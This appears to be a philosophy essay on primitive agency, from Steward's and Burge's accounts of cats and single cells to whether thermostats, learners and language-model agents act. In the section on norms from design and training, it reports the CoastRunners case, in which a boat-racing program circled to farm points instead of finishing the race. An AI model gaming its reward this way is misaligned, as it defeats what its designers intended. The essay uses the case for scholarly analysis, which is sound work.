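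### Steward on animals that settle what they do

Helen Steward's *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) suggests a way to distinguish the agent's guidance from a mechanism's. On her view, an agent *settles* what its body does. When a cat crosses a garden with a pond in the middle, it is up to the cat whether it goes round the pond to the left or the right, and it settles the matter by going one way, but the width of its pupils is not up to it. The cat can settle which way to go without treating anything as a reason to go left. Steward also counts people's fidgeting as action, and thinks philosophers have been too ready to look for an intention behind every such movement.

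For Steward, an agent doesn't have to act for reasons, but it must have some sort of point of view and at least simple mental states such as wanting, perceiving and trying. This excludes a river flowing round a boulder, because the river doesn't want or try to do anything.

She also holds that the cat can settle which way it goes only if earlier events have not fixed its direction, so agency is incompatible with determinism. This is the most disputed part of her view. Someone could reply that the cat settles the matter as long as its own wants and perceptions determine the outcome, even if earlier events determined those. But we can accept that cats are agents without resolving this dispute.

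A Davidsonian could say that the cat acts for a reason after all, because it wants to reach the far wall and sees that the pond is in the way. Hurley and Railton could agree, but Davidson could not, because the cat has no language. Alternatively, a Davidsonian could say that the cat performs no action when it walks round the pond. This fits Davidson's own view, but it depends on his claim that every believer must be capable of surprise, which he did not establish. It is much more obvious that a cat does something when it stalks a bird than that belief requires language.

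Steward and Burge argue that some animal actions do not derive from reasons, according to *Primitive Action*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) description of a project Wong has led since 2024. If they are right, the description says, the philosophy of action needs a "reorientation", because nearly all current theories descend from Anscombe or Davidson and treat reason as essential to action. Burge goes further than Steward by counting some single-celled organisms without minds as agents.

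### Running for the bus

Whether the cat acts for a reason depends partly on what "for a reason" means. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that philosophers have failed to distinguish two kinds of action. Suppose we run for the last bus as it is about to leave, but miss it by a wide margin. We may have run because we might reach the bus before it left, or because the driver might see us and wait. Perhaps we had neither thought in mind, and felt only dismay at the prospect of missing the bus. Even so, one of these considerations may have made the difference, in the sense that we would not have run without it.

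Butterfill calls actions done without a reason "information-based but unreflective". They happen because they are in fact a reasonable way to achieve the agent's purpose, and the agent needs to care only about the result. In what he calls actions done for reasons, the agent is aware of a consideration *as* a reason and acts partly because of that awareness. She need not be actively thinking about the reason, but she could explain her action without having to work out afterwards why she did it.

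Butterfill appeals to Balleine and Dickinson's experiments with rats to show that unreflective actions are purposive. After their illness, the rats kept pressing a lever for sugar until they encountered the sugar again. He argues that a simple association between the lever and something the rats now disliked should have reduced the pressing from the start. Their persistence is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a model-free learner would also keep pressing. Better evidence comes from the rats that pressed less because they had tasted the sugar again before the test. They seem to have been pressing *in order to* get sugar, even though rats probably cannot think about their reasons.

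To show that the other kind exists too, Butterfill imagines Tom, who wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha. He overtakes recklessly, though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. If he had thought it would, he would have been mistaken but not irrational. He is irrational because he goes against what he sees as a reason. We cannot explain this only by the conditions under which that type of action normally succeeds, because those conditions always favour the action. People do sometimes pursue an aim in a way they know will defeat it, even if a sceptic might say that Tom just wanted the thrill of overtaking. It is hard to describe what goes wrong in such cases without mentioning people's own view of their reasons.

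Railton's account implies that the rat presses the lever for a reason, while Butterfill denies it. They may still agree about what goes on in the rat, since both think that its pressing is sensitive to what makes pressing worthwhile. Butterfill reserves "done for a reason" for an agent that is also aware of this.

### What is left of the reasons premise

If wanting something and responding to what would bring it about is enough for acting for a reason, the reasons premise fits these cases fairly well. Jane, the runner and the rat all meet this condition. The idle tongue movement may not, but it may not be an action either. The spider is a counterexample only if it is an agent that wants nothing. But on this reading, the understanding premise requires only the minimal understanding that Railton's rats have, and some planning programs may have that too.

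If acting for a reason instead requires the agent to see a consideration as favouring what she does, the understanding premise is much stronger. But the reasons premise is then false, because Jane sees nothing in favour of attacking the picture and the runner does not think about why she should run. A defender of the argument from reasons cannot use the undemanding sense of "reason" in line 2 and the demanding one in line 3.

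She can still make the weaker claim that every agent is *able* to act for reasons in the demanding sense. Jane and the runner have that ability, so they are not counterexamples. But the claim denies agency to rats, cats and probably young infants as well as machines, which is a serious drawback. Anyone who thinks that a cat does something when it stalks a bird, but that it cannot see anything *as* a reason, has to reject the weaker claim too.

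Someone who thinks agency requires understanding might say that animals act only in a lesser sense. Stout (2004), in *Internalising Practical Reasons*, argues that even if there is a good notion of action without reason, such as O'Shaughnessy's, acting for a reason is still central to understanding agency. This is plausible, but acting for a reason could be central to agency without being necessary for it. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to say anything positive about simpler kinds. At most, the reply shows that machines without understanding lack the kind of agency that adult humans have, but they might still have the kind that cats have.

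If agents do not need reasons at all, the argument from reasons fails at line 2, whether or not machines understand anything, but this does not show that any machine is an agent. Someone who agrees with Steward can still argue that machines are not agents because every agent has a mind and machines have none. This argument has the advantage of allowing cats to be agents, but its claim that machines have no minds also needs defending, and Burge rejects the premise that every agent has a mind.

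## Burge's account of agency without a mind

A paramecium is a single cell that swims through pond water by beating thousands of tiny hairs called cilia. It has no brain or nerves, so it presumably wants nothing and, by Steward's standard, is not an agent. Burge (2009) argued in *Primitive agency and natural norms* that it is an agent, and he repeated the argument, largely in the same words, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). If he is right, an agent needs neither a mind nor the ability to act for reasons.

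Burge wrote his dissertation under Davidson but came to disagree with him strongly about agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* describes Burge's long resistance to "hyper-intellectualization", the habit of explaining simple abilities by sophisticated ones. He thinks philosophers of action do this because they model everything animals do on the intentional actions of adults who speak a language.

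### From swimming to digestion

Burge starts with examples such as eating, swimming, navigating, mating and caring for young. He thinks we already regard these as things an animal does, whichever animal it is. He then says what they have in common. In a passage that Pollon quotes, he describes action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that issues from its central capacities and not purely from its subsystems. He offers this as a guide, not a definition. It has four elements:

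- *Functioning* behaviour contributes to the organism's survival and reproduction. Swimming, for example, brings a paramecium to food.
- Behaviour is *by the whole organism* if we attribute it to the organism and not to a part. The paramecium swims, but its gullet expands.
- In *coordinated* behaviour, the parts work together. If each cilium beat at random, the cell would get nowhere.
- Behaviour issues from *central capacities* if the coordination comes from abilities that govern the organism as a whole, and not from some local mechanism.

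When a paramecium swims into an obstacle, calcium flows into the cell, the voltage across its membrane changes, and cilia all over its body reverse their beat. The paramecium backs away, turns and swims in a new direction. When it eats, Burge says, it rotates until the side with the gullet faces the food. An amoeba has no gullet, so it extends parts of its body around its prey, closes them, and digests the prey in a small sac. Digestion is useful and orderly too, but it goes on inside the amoeba while the amoeba does other things.

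| What happens | How Burge's account classifies it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A paramecium turns and eats | Action | The whole cell does it in a coordinated way |
| Its gullet expands, or proteins cross its membrane | Not behaviour | It belongs to a part of the cell |
| A person's leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee | Not behaviour | It belongs to a reflex arc |
| An animal shivers, coughs or sneezes | Passive behaviour | The whole animal does it, but a peripheral mechanism normally produces it |

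In Burge's account, the appeal to central capacities separates eating from coughing. Coughing has a function, since it clears the airway, and the whole animal coughs. Burge still doesn't count it as an action unless a person does it deliberately, say to attract attention. He also counts a deer's freezing in the headlights as passive, because he thinks the function of freezing is to shut the central capacities down.

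### Sensing without perceiving

Burge denies that the paramecium perceives the obstacle. As Schwarz explains in *Review of Tyler Burge*, he distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but they don't represent it as being any age. Burge takes perception to be the most basic kind of representation. In perception, an organism attributes properties to things around it, and it can get them wrong.

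Burge looks for perception in sensory systems that can separate the effects of the thing sensed from the effects of the conditions of sensing it. For example, a white plate still looks white in shadow, although it then reflects less light than a grey plate in the sun. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes "objectification", Burge's term for the process by which perceptual systems come to represent things that exist independently of the mind.

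A paramecium does not seem to do anything like this. It responds to the chemicals that reach its surface, so it responds in the same way to a weak source nearby and a strong source further away when both produce the same concentration there. We can explain its response by these chemicals and by what the response is good for. Adding that the cell *represents* a source of food would not explain anything more.

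This standard is much lower than Davidson's. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge thinks that human infants and many animals perceive, because perceivers don't have to represent the conditions that make perception possible. Ruth Millikan sets a still lower standard, arguing that even single-celled organisms have elementary representations. If she is right, and if such states are enough for a mind, the paramecium is not an example of agency without a mind. But it could still be an example of agency without reasons, since an organism can represent a chemical without seeing it as a reason to turn.

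### Norms that nobody has to grasp

An amoeba may close around a spot that a paramecium has just left. It has failed to catch its prey, but it doesn't know that. Burge explains this failure by *natural norms*, standards of doing well or badly that apply to an organism whether or not it understands them. The standard here comes from what engulfing is for. More than one standard can apply, since the amoeba may have moved as well as any amoeba could and still have lost its prey.

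Davidson could say that such a standard is not the amoeba's own, as he could of the rat that stops pressing a useless lever. Burge can agree, because he does not require agents to accept the standards that apply to them, or even to be able to think of them. Natural norms show only that behaviour can succeed or fail without a mind to set its aim. Being subject to them does not make something an agent, since a heart can also pump well or badly.

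In one sense there are still reasons for what the paramecium does, since food on its left favours a turn to the left. But the paramecium doesn't turn in light of that fact. On Burge's view it lacks even the thin grasp that Railton's account attributes to a rat, because it doesn't represent what turning will bring about or how good that would be. If the paramecium is an agent, it is a counterexample to the reasons premise, to the weaker claim that every agent is *able* to act for reasons, and to the claim that every agent has a mind.

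The argument depends on whether a paramecium's swimming is an action. Burge takes swimming to be the same active kind of behaviour in a paramecium, a fish and a person, but his examples don't establish this by themselves, because the same verb can describe very different things. A swallow and a dandelion seed both fly, for example, but only the swallow acts. Burge has to use his criterion to explain why the paramecium's swimming is like the swallow's flight and not the seed's.

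### Looking for the centre of a cell

Pollon thinks the criterion cannot do this. Burge says that in larger animals the central processes are roughly those the central nervous system controls, and that we can begin to draw a similar distinction in a paramecium. Pollon looks for something in the cell that could play this role.

Pollon concludes that control in a single cell is too diffuse for any one part to be its centre. The nucleus is the obvious candidate, but through its genes it regulates nearly everything in the cell, including digestion, so almost everything the cell does would count as central. If we count only what the nucleus controls directly, cell division is central but swimming is not, because swimming depends more directly on the membrane and on the *cytoskeleton*, a mesh of filaments that gives the cell its shape. If we choose the membrane instead, cell division is no longer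 central, but the transfer of proteins is, and Burge wanted to exclude that.

He finds the same problem in animals that do have a central nervous system. The hypothalamus triggers shivering and the brainstem helps to produce coughs, and both are parts of the brain. If only the cerebral hemispheres counted as central, actions would be behaviour that representations control, because most perceiving and planning happens there. Burge would then have the kind of account he set out to replace, and single cells would no longer be agents.

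Burge anticipates some of this. He writes, "I doubt that there is an independent criterion for whole-individual agency", and adds that anatomy is not always a guide. In his view, the fact that an amoeba is *eating* seems to count as much towards its being active as any fact about coordination. A defender could also appeal to his work on concepts, which holds that people can use a concept competently before anyone can state what its instances have in common, and that experts may later correct both the examples and the description. The defender could then say that Burge has identified something real, even though others still have to work out what it is.

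Pollon replies that this defence would make Burge's account trivial, because no evidence could refute it. A follower of Davidson could accept Burge's list and add that eating is a real action only when beliefs and desires explain it. Someone else could accept the list and extend it to anything that seems to move by itself, including the wind. Under this defence, Burge's account would be compatible with both views.

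The charge of triviality goes too far. Burge says that there can be action without representation, which a follower of Davidson has to deny. Biologists can also test what he says about particular organisms. In the early 1970s Ching Kung and Roger Eckert studied mutant paramecia known as "pawns" because, like the chess piece, they cannot go backwards. The mutants' membranes don't let in the calcium that normally makes the cilia reverse, but they can still feed and divide. So backing away depends on an electrical change that coordinates the cilia, and this mechanism is at least partly separate from the ones that keep the cell alive. If researchers had found that each cilium reversed only when it touched the obstacle itself, the claim that the whole cell coordinates its backing away would be much weaker.

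But this is evidence of coordination, and Pollon's main complaint was about centrality. The electrical change coordinates backing away, but it doesn't explain what backing away has in common with eating and mating. Digestion also requires many parts of a cell to work together, so if coordination were enough, digestion would count as an action too. Burge's willingness to count eating as an action simply because it is eating does not help either. Pollon is right that Burge needs to distinguish "central capacities" from others and has not yet explained how.

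### The best overall place to be

Pollon proposes starting from movement instead. He uses the term *Utopic Behavior* for when an organism moves itself through its environment towards the best overall place to be, given its often competing needs. His account allows for representations but doesn't require them.

One of Pollon's two main examples is *Daphnia*, a tiny freshwater crustacean. Food is more plentiful near the surface, but fish that hunt by sight are there too, so *Daphnia* typically feeds there at night and sinks by day. The other is *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that swims towards light it can use and away from light strong enough to damage it. Pollon argues that both organisms use several kinds of information and trade one need off against another, whereas Kim Sterelny had pictured the simplest behaviour as one fixed response to one signal.

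This proposal could be refuted in the way Pollon wants, because biologists might have found that simple organisms respond to each feature of their surroundings separately, without trade-offs. It also makes human action continuous with that of simpler organisms, since someone who walks to the fridge for a drink is moving to a better place too.

However, Pollon separates action from other behaviour by requiring a change of location, and people do many things without changing location. A woman can raise her hand to greet a friend without leaving her chair. A barnacle cemented to a rock eats by sweeping food from the water with its legs. Pollon may have found one very old and widespread kind of agency, but his proposal does not distinguish actions from other behaviour among the things we do while sitting still.

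### Do bacteria act?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims more or less straight for a second or so, tumbles into a random new direction and swims again. It cannot steer towards sugar, but it tumbles less often if the concentration of sugar has been rising over the past few seconds, so it drifts towards the sugar.

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, thinks that philosophers misdescribe such cases because they assume that agency requires cognition. This assumption leaves them two options, treating bacteria as mere automata or crediting them with full-blown cognition. Fulda thinks bacteria are too adaptive to be automata but lack the open-ended sensitivity to rational norms that full-blown cognition requires. He defines agency as a capacity to respond to *affordances*, the opportunities and dangers that an environment presents to a particular organism. Agency in this sense comes in degrees,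 and bacteria have a little of it.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes two marks of a system with goals. *Persistence* is keeping to a path towards the goal despite disturbances, and *plasticity* is changing the path when circumstances require it. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. An amoeba hunting a paramecium moves quite differently, but the pattern is similar. The goal also sets a standard for these movements, so a left turn is appropriate if catching the prey requires it.

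This approach does not need to locate a centre of control, because it looks at patterns in what a system does. But it counts too many things as agency to distinguish what we do from what merely happens in us. Fulda also finds agency in white blood cells that chase bacteria, in DNA repair and even in protein folding. When a white blood cell hunts a bacterium in a person's blood, the cell may be doing something, but the person is not doing it. Burge can explain why, because he requires the whole organism to act.

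### Whether agency explains anything in biology

Fulda belongs to a wider movement of philosophers and biologists who treat organisms as agents. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) criticize a strong version of this idea, on which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. They argue that it is unsound and doesn't help research.

DiFrisco and Gawne think that persistence and plasticity are far too common to show that something has a goal. Animals tend towards death from many different starting points and despite many disturbances, but death is not their goal. The same behaviour usually fits many possible goals, and we can't ask a cell which one it has. They think natural selection supplies the answer, because what looks like a simple organism's goal is really an adaptation. In their view, once we know how the behaviour works and why it evolved, there is nothing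 left for agency to explain. For example, saying that a body pursues the goal of healing a wound does not help us predict when healing will fail.

The objection about goals is serious for Fulda, who treats goals as independent of natural selection, but less so for Burge, who ties function to survival and mating. He can say that engulfing is for feeding, rather than for some other result, because feeding is how engulfing helped earlier amoebae survive. He can also accept that chemistry explains each movement. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne chose too broad a target, and Burge's criterion does not commit him to the view they attack. Explaining a behaviour by natural selection also does not show that it is not an action, since selection helps explain actions such as a cat stalking a bird.

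DiFrisco and Gawne have another argument that applies more directly to Burge. They say that closer study often shows that a part is responsible for what we had credited to the whole. In mammals, for instance, a small group of neurons largely controls the daily rhythm of sleeping and waking. They add that we can't test whether the whole organism causes something, because we can't interfere with the whole without interfering with its parts. But this reasoning would also count against saying that a woman raises her arm, which she does even though her nerves and muscles raise it. When we say that the whole organism acts, we aren't proposing an extra cause alongside its parts.

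The best defence of explanations in terms of goals is that they identify patterns that are real even if mechanisms produce them. The chemistry of one hunt shows how an amoeba moved, but it doesn't by itself show what that hunt has in common with a cheetah's, or with another in which the amoeba moved differently. A critic can fairly reply that a good model of the mechanism would also predict where the amoeba would have gone if its prey had turned. So we may not, in principle, need goals to explain the amoeba's behaviour, but the pattern could still be real.

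Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, defend a moderate view of this kind. They think goal-based explanations are useful because they are brief and suggest hypotheses, although a full physical explanation is always possible in principle. They also warn that such explanations can mislead. For example, biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve the queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

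They also test whether something is a candidate for having goals by considering whether it could keep itself going and reproduce if moved to a random place within its normal surroundings. A free-living cell could, as could most whole organisms and a hive of honey bees. A gene or a heart could not, because it works only in a particular position within something larger.

The test gives Burge a principled reason to attribute swimming to the paramecium and not to its cilia, but it does not identify agents, because plants pass it and Burge denies that plants act. It also can't distinguish eating from coughing, because the animal that coughs is the same self-sustaining whole as the animal that eats.

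### A possible test for central capacities

Perhaps centrality has to do with how an organism settles between the things it could do. A cat stalking a bird will break off if a dog appears, whereas a sneeze, once started, usually runs its course whatever else is going on. On this suggestion, behaviour is central if it depends on a capacity to switch between behaviours of the whole organism according to how things are going for it, though no particular organ has to do the switching.

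There is some evidence of this capacity in single cells. *Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped cell that lives attached to a surface. In 2019 Joseph Dexter and colleagues found that, when repeatedly irritated, it can switch between several ways of avoiding the irritant in a non-random order. It may bend away, reverse its cilia, contract or finally let go and swim off. If its next move depends on what it has already tried, it is doing more than reacting separately to each irritation, as a knee reacts to each tap.

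Burge does not propose this test, and it may not give him all the examples he wants. Paramecia take in food more or less continuously as they swim, so their eating may not compete with anything else they do. But the test could define "central" in a way that experiments can help assess, without appealing to beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks that every action requires wanting something will still deny that *Stentor* acts when it lets go. She then has to explain what wanting adds, since the whole cell lets go, this helps it survive, and it might have done something else instead.

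## Whether a machine can have primitive agency

When an irritant drives *Stentor* to let go of its perch, something is going badly for the cell, which may die if it stays. It is harder to say what could go well or badly for a machine. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 19 degrees, and it keeps the room warm even if somebody leaves a window open. But a cold room is bad for the people in it, not for the thermostat.

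Anyone who thinks that machines could have primitive agency faces a dilemma. If such agency requires only behaviour that keeps to a goal despite disturbances, a thermostat is an agent, and calling something an agent tells us very little. Burge avoids this by requiring that behaviour contribute to an organism's survival and reproduction. But no machine is an organism, so his requirement excludes them all, even a machine that understood everything people understand. A better condition would exclude the thermostat for a reason other than its not being alive, and would leave open whether other machines qualify.

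### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for being an agent, without mentioning life or a mind. A system is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is *autonomous* if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can change the rules by which it changes state. An ordinary thermostat is only interactive, but one that learns when the household goes to bed and turns itself down in advance seems to meet all three criteria.

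Whether a system meets these criteria for agency depends on the *level of abstraction*, which is a choice of what to observe about it. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move. After a loss she removes the beads that Menace played, and after a win she adds more of them, so Menace gradually stops losing. Someone who watches only the games will see Menace change how it plays, and can count it as an agent. But if they also see the boxes and the operator's instructions, they will find one fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

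This may suit practical purposes, since most people who use software never see its code, but it makes agency depend on what an observer can see. A neuroscientist who recorded every change in a man's brain might also find fixed rules for strengthening and weakening connections, but observing them would not stop him from being an agent.

The criteria are also too easy to meet. A woman's immune system responds to infections, changes between infections and learns to respond differently, but, as with Fulda's white blood cells, she does none of this. Floridi and Sanders could say that the immune system is itself an agent. But then being an agent in their sense would not show that a system *does* things in the sense in which she does something when she raises her arm.

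Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argues that language models show a system can act successfully without intelligence, and without having to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so more effectively, whereas reinforcement learning improved ChatGPT's answers. Floridi therefore accepts the machine premise, that artificial systems lack understanding, but still holds that some of them are agents.

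Some of his evidence is out of date, such as ChatGPT's failure in early 2023 to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. AI systems that prove long-open conjectures are intelligent in the sense that they are good at solving problems, so his thesis is easier to defend if it is about agency without *understanding*. Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, comes closer to this by describing systems that act effectively "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

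But the dispute is about whether these systems act. Wong lists Floridi among the writers who simply assume that artificial systems can act, which overlooks Floridi's 2004 criteria for agency. Still, the contrast with the wave does not show that these systems act, because AlexNet also learned to do better and was not an agent by Butlin's standard.

One can also accept that very simple machines are agents. Striano argues in *Can Artificial Agents Act* that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency, as part of a theory that extends agency to any artificial entity. This view is consistent, but we would then need another word for the difference between a cat that stalks a bird and a device that switches on a boiler.

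### What is up to a language model

Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who has to understand what to ask for and whether the result is good. In her view, the agent is the user and the model together, and that pair has intelligence. This objection is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because software can now work for hours on a single instruction. Moreover, a translator does the translating even if she works only when a client sends her a text and the client checks the result.

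Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is so broad that it includes earthquakes. But she quotes a definition that Floridi and Sanders offer as a first attempt and then reject as too broad, so her objection does not apply to their three criteria.

Van Lier's own proposal is more useful. Like Steward, she thinks an agent is something that things can be *up to*. She explains this with Edmund Husserl's phrase "indeterminate determinability". We can roughly predict how a close friend will take an insult, because the friend has a settled character and a past, but she may still surprise us. A language model's output seems to fit this description, since the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words and a random draw picks one. Van Lier does not conclude that the model is an agent, and asks whether the patterns in its text are its own or ours, and whether it can choose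 not to respond.

The random draw is a poor basis for agency. A roulette wheel also combines fixed probabilities with unpredictable results, and nothing is up to the wheel. Engineers can set a model to always output its most probable word, and it would be strange if this setting turned an agent into a non-agent. Van Lier's question about not responding is better, because models do decline requests, but whether declining is up to the model depends on what makes it decline.

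Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil offer a condition that does not rely on chance. They hold that an agent's actions and goals always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, how it can interact with its surroundings, and what those surroundings are like. Its actions and goals change these factors in turn. The condition requires neither life nor consciousness. They conclude that current language models do not meet it, but suggest that a system might if it combined the design of Smallville's inhabitants with modules like Coscientist, a program that plans and runs chemistry experiments.

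Requiring an agent's responses to depend on its past is reasonable for the agency of a cat, but too demanding for *primitive* agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that single-celled organisms lack the kind of autonomy they have in mind, because a cell's reaction to light seems to depend on what kind of cell it is and not on its past. *Stentor* may be a partial exception, since its next response may depend on what it has just tried. But a paramecium that backs away from an obstacle probably isn't drawing on its past, and Burge counts its backing away as an action.

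### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), treat even very simple cell-like systems as clear examples of agents. They require three things of an agent:

- *Individuality*. The system itself creates the distinction between it and its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because somebody uses them as one, whereas a cell builds the membrane that encloses it.
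- *Interactional asymmetry*. The system is a source of activity and not only something that outside forces push around. It need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings.
- *Normativity*. The system regulates its activity according to norms. As Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live*, explains, the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from within her, but they are not her actions, because they do not serve her self-maintenance or anything else of value to her.

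On this account, a bacterium's norms come from what it needs to survive. Sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food, whether or not anybody judges how it is doing. A candle flame also needs a steady supply of fuel and air, but Tomczyk reports Di Paolo's view that an agent must also be *adaptive*, or able to improve its situation when conditions turn against it. A bacterium can swim away from a place where food is scarce, but a flame cannot move out of a draught.

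Barandiaran and colleagues support the individuality condition with a regress argument. If a system has boundaries only because an observer draws them, something must also give the observer her boundaries, and if that is another observer, the same question arises again. They conclude that an agent must define itself. They think most robots count as single things only because their parts are joined together and people find the whole useful.

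The regress shows that some things must have boundaries that no observer gave them, but not that a thing has to *make* its own boundaries to have them. For example, a robot's control program can move the robot's arm directly but can move a chair only by using the arm. This is true whoever built the robot and whether or not anyone is watching.

Being alive is not one of these conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk expects that an artificial system with this kind of autonomy would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Other philosophers have argued that agency requires metabolism. Anne Sophie Meincke replied in "Bio-Agency and the Possibility of Artificial Agents" (2018) that this goes too far, because it draws conclusions about every possible agent from the agents we happen to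 know. The restrictive side of the dilemma therefore excludes present machines because they do not keep themselves in existence, but it need not exclude a machine just because it is not alive.

Barandiaran and Lola Almendros later applied the conditions to language models in "Transforming Agency" (2024). They concluded that a language model is not a product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms and is at most partly the source of its exchanges with users. In a May 2026 talk, summarised by Facal (2026) in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Barandiaran suggested that current AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency. This reverses Floridi's slogan, but the two may not disagree much about how language models work. Floridi could accept that nothing matters to ChatGPT, and Barandiaran could accept that ChatGPT changes the world and learned to do so more successfully.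 They disagree about whether an agent must have something at stake.

### Survival and action

Many actions do nothing for the survival of whoever performs them. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. Swimming upstream is plainly something it does, although it would live longer at sea. If a defender of the account replies that an agent's activity has to sustain the agent only in general, not on every occasion, she needs another explanation of why reaching the spawning ground counts as success. The obvious one is natural selection, since salmon that got there left descendants. That norm comes from the history of the species, not from what keeps this salmon alive.

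A paralysed patient whom machines feed and keep breathing can still blink to answer a question. Her blink is an action, although her survival no longer depends on anything she does. Her cells are still maintaining themselves, as the defender can point out, but that doesn't explain what makes the blink an action, because they would be doing the same if her eyelid had merely twitched.

Tomczyk reports that Barandiaran recognises autonomy in patterns of sensing and moving as well as in the chemistry of staying alive, so he doesn't think all norms come from that chemistry. This makes the account more plausible for the patient. But if norms can come from something other than survival, we need an argument that they can't come from design or training.

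### Norms from design and training

One argument is that a machine's goals belong to the people who made it. At the symposium that Facal describes, Marion Korosec-Serfaty used Aristotle's distinction between natural things, whose purposes come from within, and artefacts, whose purposes come from outside. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adds that any goals an AI system sets for itself are sub-goals of those its designers chose. This would be true even of artificial organisms that reproduced, if scientists had given them that ability because it was cheaper than building each generation from scratch. Popa thinks this rules out moral responsibility, but she still allows AI systems a minimal form of agency. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* goes further and denies that current systems have genuine agency, partly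 because they work within pre-programmed objectives.

Suppose chemists assemble a bacterium molecule by molecule to produce insulin, and it is otherwise exactly like a natural one. Both cells swim towards sugar in the same way. If the natural cell acts when it does this, it is hard to deny that the artificial one does too, although its makers had a purpose for it. So the fact that a system's purpose came from someone else does not show that the system cannot act. Barandiaran and colleagues can agree that the artificial cell acts, because it also keeps itself alive. The example counts only against arguments based on where a machine's goals came from.

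Training can also give a system a standard that differs from what its designers wanted. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points, which a boat earns by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The program was doing well by the standard it had acquired in training, even though it was failing to do what its designers wanted. That standard did not depend on how anyone interpreted the program, because the rewards would have strengthened the circling even if nobody had been watching.

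A defender of the viability account will say that nothing was at stake for the program. A bacterium dies if it stops finding food, whereas a program that scores zero goes on existing. The difference is real, but the salmon and the patient suggest that an action need not serve the agent's survival.

A function from design or training is not enough for agency, since AlexNet and thermostats have functions too. But we could combine it with the test drawn from *Stentor*, that a system can switch between behaviours of the whole system according to how things are going for it. A machine would then have primitive agency if its design or training gives it needs and it can give up one activity for another when those needs compete. Thermostats, and even air conditioners that can both heat and cool, fail this test because they have only temperature to correct.

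### Five machines compared

The table applies these conditions to a thermostat and four more capable systems. The vacuum cleaner maps the rooms and returns to its dock when its battery runs low. The game-playing program is still in training. The software agent runs an online shop for months, keeps notes and has a limited computing budget.

| System | Floridi and Sanders's criteria | Its own history shapes what it does | Balances competing needs | Keeps itself going |
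|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only interactivity | No | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Arguably all three | Slightly, through its map | Yes, cleaning against charging | Only by recharging |
| Game-playing learner | All three | Yes, but its goal is fixed | Yes, within the game | No |
| Language model answering one prompt | Interactivity, perhaps the others | Only through its training | At most within the answer | No |
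| Long-running software agent | All three | Yes, through its notes | Yes, between tasks and costs | Slightly at most |

The vacuum cleaner comes closer to meeting the combined condition than we might expect. It balances two needs, because it stops cleaning to recharge and then resumes where it left off. Chai and Railton were already willing to count a vacuum cleaner as an agent to a low degree. Someone who finds it absurd to call a vacuum cleaner an agent can reject the combined condition. But if she thinks that a paramecium acts, she has to say what it has that the vacuum cleaner lacks. Her best answer is probably that the paramecium builds and repairs itself, but she then has to explain why this matters to whether its swimming is an action.

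The game-playing learner may break off fetching a key to dodge an enemy. One could object that it has only one need, a high score, to which everything else is only a means. But a biologist could similarly say that feeding and escaping matter to a cell's evolution only through their effect on reproduction, and the cell still has to choose between them. At the symposium, Clémence Bergerot applied conditions much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues to reinforcement learners. She found that the learners met all of them in a rudimentary form, limited because designers specify a learner's goals and the boundary between it and its environment.

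A language model that answers one prompt is a weaker candidate for primitive agency. It can pick up a new rule from examples in the prompt, and it may detect a mistake and start again, so its behavior isn't simply a fixed response to a stimulus. But unless another program saves the exchange, the model is unchanged afterwards, and it has no needs that persist from one answer to the next.

The software agent has such needs. It might put off answering customers because stock is running out, or use a cheaper model to save money. It is less clear what the agent is. Thousands of other agents may use the same language model at once, and the owner may replace the model overnight while keeping the notes. Van Lier asks whether the hardware and the internet belong to such a system or to its environment. A vacuum cleaner has a body that settles most of these questions.

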